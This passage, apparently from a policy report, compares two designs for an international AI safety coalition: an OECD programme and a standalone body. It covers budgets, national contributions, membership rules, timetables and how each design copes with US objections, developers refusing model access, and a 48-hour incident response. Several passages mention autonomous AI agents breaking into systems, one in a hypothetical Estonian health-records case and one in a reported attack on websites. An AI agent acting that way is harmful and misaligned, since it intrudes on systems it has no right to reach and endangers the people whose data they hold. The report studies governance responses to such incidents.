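| Computing and secure communications | 2.0 | 2.0 | Assumption |
| Offices and administration | 0.8 | 1.2 | A: the OECD's charges to the TOSSD forum. B: assumption of €50,000 per person |
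| Total | 7.0 | 8.0 | |

Design B costs about €1 million more, or €50,000 per country, which is too little to decide between the two. The guess about computing costs matters more, since doubling that item would add €2 million to either design.

Neither budget would pay for a testing laboratory. Britain spends roughly £66 million (about €75 million) a year on its AI Security Institute, more than nine times the cost of Design B. The coalition's six testers could therefore write methods and compare results, but national institutes would have to run most of the tests. The IEA spends tens of millions of euros a year, but mostly on energy data and analysis, so its budget is a poor guide to the cost of an incident desk.

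Each OECD member pays an equal share of the core budget plus an amount based on its national income, according to the *Secretary-General’s Report to Ministers 2019* (2019). If the coalition divided a tenth of its costs equally and the rest by GDP, Germany would pay about €1.8 million a year in Design A, Canada €830,000, Singapore €260,000, Kenya €90,000 and Moldova €46,000, based on rough GDP figures for 2025. The amounts for Singapore, Kenya and Moldova include a 10 per cent surcharge for countries outside the OECD. Design B has no surcharge, so those three would pay nearly the same as in Design A, while Germany would pay about €2.0 million and Canada €950,000.

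Germany would pay around 40 times as much as Moldova for the same vote. It might accept this while the majority cannot impose new duties, but probably not if the body later gained that power.

The founders should also make contributions compulsory. The TOSSD forum relies on voluntary contributions, and in April 2024 it lacked €593,000 for 2026, more than a third of that year's budget. The OECD's decision could oblige members to pay in Design A, but in Design B the obligation would only be political.

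### Design A: a programme at the OECD

The founding text would be a decision of the OECD's Council, a few pages long. It would name the 20 participants, create a governing board with the voting rules above, and let the participants adopt their budget without the other members. It would also have to restrict access to incident reports to participants, because officials from the 25 OECD members outside the coalition might otherwise expect to see them.

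The seven countries from outside the OECD are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Under an OECD resolution (2022), they could take part in one of three ways. The fees in the table come from the OECD's list for 2026.

| Status | Confidential discussions | Part in decisions | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitee | No | No | None |
| Participant | No | No | €14,100 for a committee |
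| Associate | Yes | Yes | In an opt-in programme, a share calculated as for members, or €21,150 if that is higher |

Only the third status, Associate, would be adequate for a registry of unrepaired weaknesses. An Associate can sit on the body's steering bureau, and the Council can agree to call it a "member" of that body. But the Council must approve each country by mutual agreement, so a single OECD member can keep a country out.

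After the Council approves a country, the country must also accept, which can take months. In an OECD project on climate policy, the Council approved Singapore and South Africa on the same day in June 2022. According to the OECD, Singapore's letter of acceptance is dated almost nine months later and South Africa's almost 15. Countries remained Invitees until they accepted. The resolution lets the Council set different terms when it founds an opt-in programme, so the coalition should ask for full rights for all seven from the first day, though the Council may not agree.

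Working through the OECD's existing AI partnership would be no easier for the coalition. Only Singapore of the seven states belongs to it, and new members need the consensus of all 44 current members, including the United States, according to the OECD. Singapore is well established there; one of its ministers co-chaired the partnership's council meeting in New Delhi in February (OECD, *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India*, 2026).

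The programme would sign a contract with each developer on which models its testers may see, how early, and what they may publish. This design assumes that the developers behind the Paris Call would agree, since they promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has gone further and suggested giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The OECD's immunities would protect whatever the developers handed over, but if the OECD refused to pay engineers extra, members would have to lend their own.

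### Design B: a body of their own

Here the founding text is a declaration of a page or two, which the 20 leaders could sign without meeting. It should be more precise than the statement behind the International Network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the statement set no specific goals and only listed things that cooperation "may include". Signing it didn't determine membership either, since Germany and Italy signed but were not among the first members, and Kenya was included without signing. The new declaration should therefore specify the members, the three jobs, the voting rule and each country's contribution.

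The national authorities would then sign an agreement in which each promises to pass on incident reports. The host country would also have to adopt a law giving the body legal personality and immunities. We assume that the Netherlands does this by December 2027 and that the body has its offices in The Hague, where the chemical weapons inspectors already have theirs. That date is optimistic, since the FSB took almost four years just to get legal personality.

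Until then, the body could not sign contracts with developers in its own name, so a national institute, perhaps Singapore's, would have to sign for it and keep the files. But all 20 members would have the same rights from the start, and the body could pay engineers whatever the members were willing to spend.

Neither coalition would include Britain, which has the strongest testing institute. At the Paris meeting in November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Under either design, members could take up the offer by contracting with the institute, without waiting for Britain to join.

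### Two timetables

The dates below are assumptions. Design A reaches its founding decision 11 months after the September Call, as the IEA did after Henry Kissinger's proposal. Design B takes six months, as the International Network did. Both then work with experts on loan and publish a first method nine months after their founding, the time the FATF needed for its recommendations.

| Month | Design A | Design B |
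|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Officials draft the decision and show it to Washington | Officials draft the declaration |
| February | Finance ministries agree on contributions | Finance ministries agree on contributions and choose The Hague |
| March | OECD committees start discussing the text | Leaders sign the declaration |
| April | Committees negotiate the budget clause | Ten experts on loan start work |
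| May | Committees discuss the seven outsiders | Agencies sign the reporting agreement |
| June | Officials answer objections | Incident desk opens in office hours |
| July | The final text goes to the Council | First emergency drill |
| August | The Council adopts the decision | Recruitment of permanent staff begins |
| September | Ten experts on loan start work | First permanent staff arrive |
| October | Participants agree on reporting rules | Desk opens day and night |
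| November | Incident desk opens in office hours | Institutes try out a draft method |
| December | First emergency drill | First common method; Dutch law takes effect |
| March 2028 | Desk opens day and night | |
| May 2028 | First common method; Singapore accepts its place | |
| November 2028 | South Africa accepts its place | |

The last two entries for Design A assume that the Council offers no special terms and that both countries take as long as they did in the climate project. Experts on loan are only a temporary solution. By mid-2024, eight of the FATF's 68 staff came from members' governments (FATF, 2025), so both designs need permanent staff before long.

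### Where each design breaks

Three events would put both designs under pressure: an American objection, a developer's refusal, and an incident that requires a meeting within 48 hours.

| Event | Design A fails | Design B fails | No choice of form can cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States objects | At the Council's vote, or when a non-member needs approval | At no formal step | An American order to developers not to cooperate |
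| A developer refuses access | When testers ask for an unreleased foreign model | At the same point, and more easily before the Dutch law takes effect | The lack of legal power over foreign laboratories |
| A meeting within 48 hours | At weekends until March 2028; later for countries without full rights | At weekends until October 2027 | The absence of the developer's government, and late discovery |

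**The United States objects.** Two days before the Call, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). If American officials kept to that position, Design A would end in August 2027 at the latest. The coalition would have spent eight months on the design but could reuse much of the text in a declaration.

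A partial objection seems just as likely. The United States kept South Africa out of this year's G20 meetings, and at the OECD it could accept the programme but refuse South Africa a place in it. The other 19 states would then have to choose between dropping a founding member and giving up the OECD as host. If the Council adopted the decision with its budget clause, the United States could no longer cut off the money, but it could still keep out countries that wanted to join later.

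The United States has no vote in Design B. It could still press individual governments to stay out, and losing Germany alone would cut the budget by a quarter.

Washington could also tell developers to withhold new models from the coalition, as it did with Britain in September. Such an order would affect both designs equally, because Design B avoids an American veto over the institution but doesn't stop Washington from blocking access to models.

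**A developer refuses access.** The testers might not learn who made the decision. Anthropic gave the British institute no explanation when it failed to share its latest Mythos model, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Waiting for the public release does not always help, because a model can be taken offline. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks this year.

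What the coalition can do next depends on national and EU law. Canada could pass a law obliging Cohere to open its models to testers. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market and fine a company that refuses. Neither power comes from the coalition's founding text or covers a model that an American company is still testing at home. For such a model, the staff of either body would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

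Until the Dutch law takes effect, a developer would have a better reason to refuse under Design B than at the OECD, because Design B has no immunities to protect the company's secrets.

**An incident requires a meeting within 48 hours.** Suppose that Estonia's cyber agency finds an unknown AI agent in the country's health records. Both designs would follow the same assumed procedure:

1. Estonia calls the incident desk, and the 48 hours begin.
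2. Within six hours, an analyst confirms the report and warns all members.
3. Within 24 hours, the analysts compare the attack with earlier ones and ask the suspected developer for its records.
4. Within 36 hours, members receive a confidential summary.
5. Within 48 hours, officials who can take decisions for their governments meet by secure video.

If Estonia called on a Friday evening, a desk that keeps office hours would fail at the first step, because it would be closed for 63 hours, from six o'clock on Friday to nine on Monday. Design B has this weakness until October 2027 and Design A until March 2028, unless members pay for night shifts sooner.

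At the OECD the coalition would also have to write the emergency procedure into the founding decision. The ordinary written procedure for dealing with non-members allows 15 days. A chair can shorten this in urgent cases, but any member can object. Even with a special procedure, a country that was still an Invitee could not attend a confidential discussion. If the agent had broken into a South African database in mid-2028, South Africa could call the desk but might have to stay out of the meeting about its own data. This is the most serious fault in Design A that the founders could prevent, but they would need the Council's consent.

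If the meeting takes place on time, the 20 governments could disconnect their own systems, share the repair and warn hospitals. If the agent came from an American laboratory, they could not order the company to shut it down or hand over its records, and no American official would be obliged to join the meeting. The coalition could offer the United States a standing invitation to emergency meetings, with no vote and no fee. American officials might well accept the invitation after a bad enough incident, whichever design they had opposed.

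The 48 hours also begin only when somebody notices the incident. In September OpenAI confirmed that autonomous software built on its models had targeted another website before the attack on Hugging Face, CNA reported. Neither an OECD decision nor a declaration would have revealed that earlier attack, though the website's owner might have reported it if there had been a desk to call.
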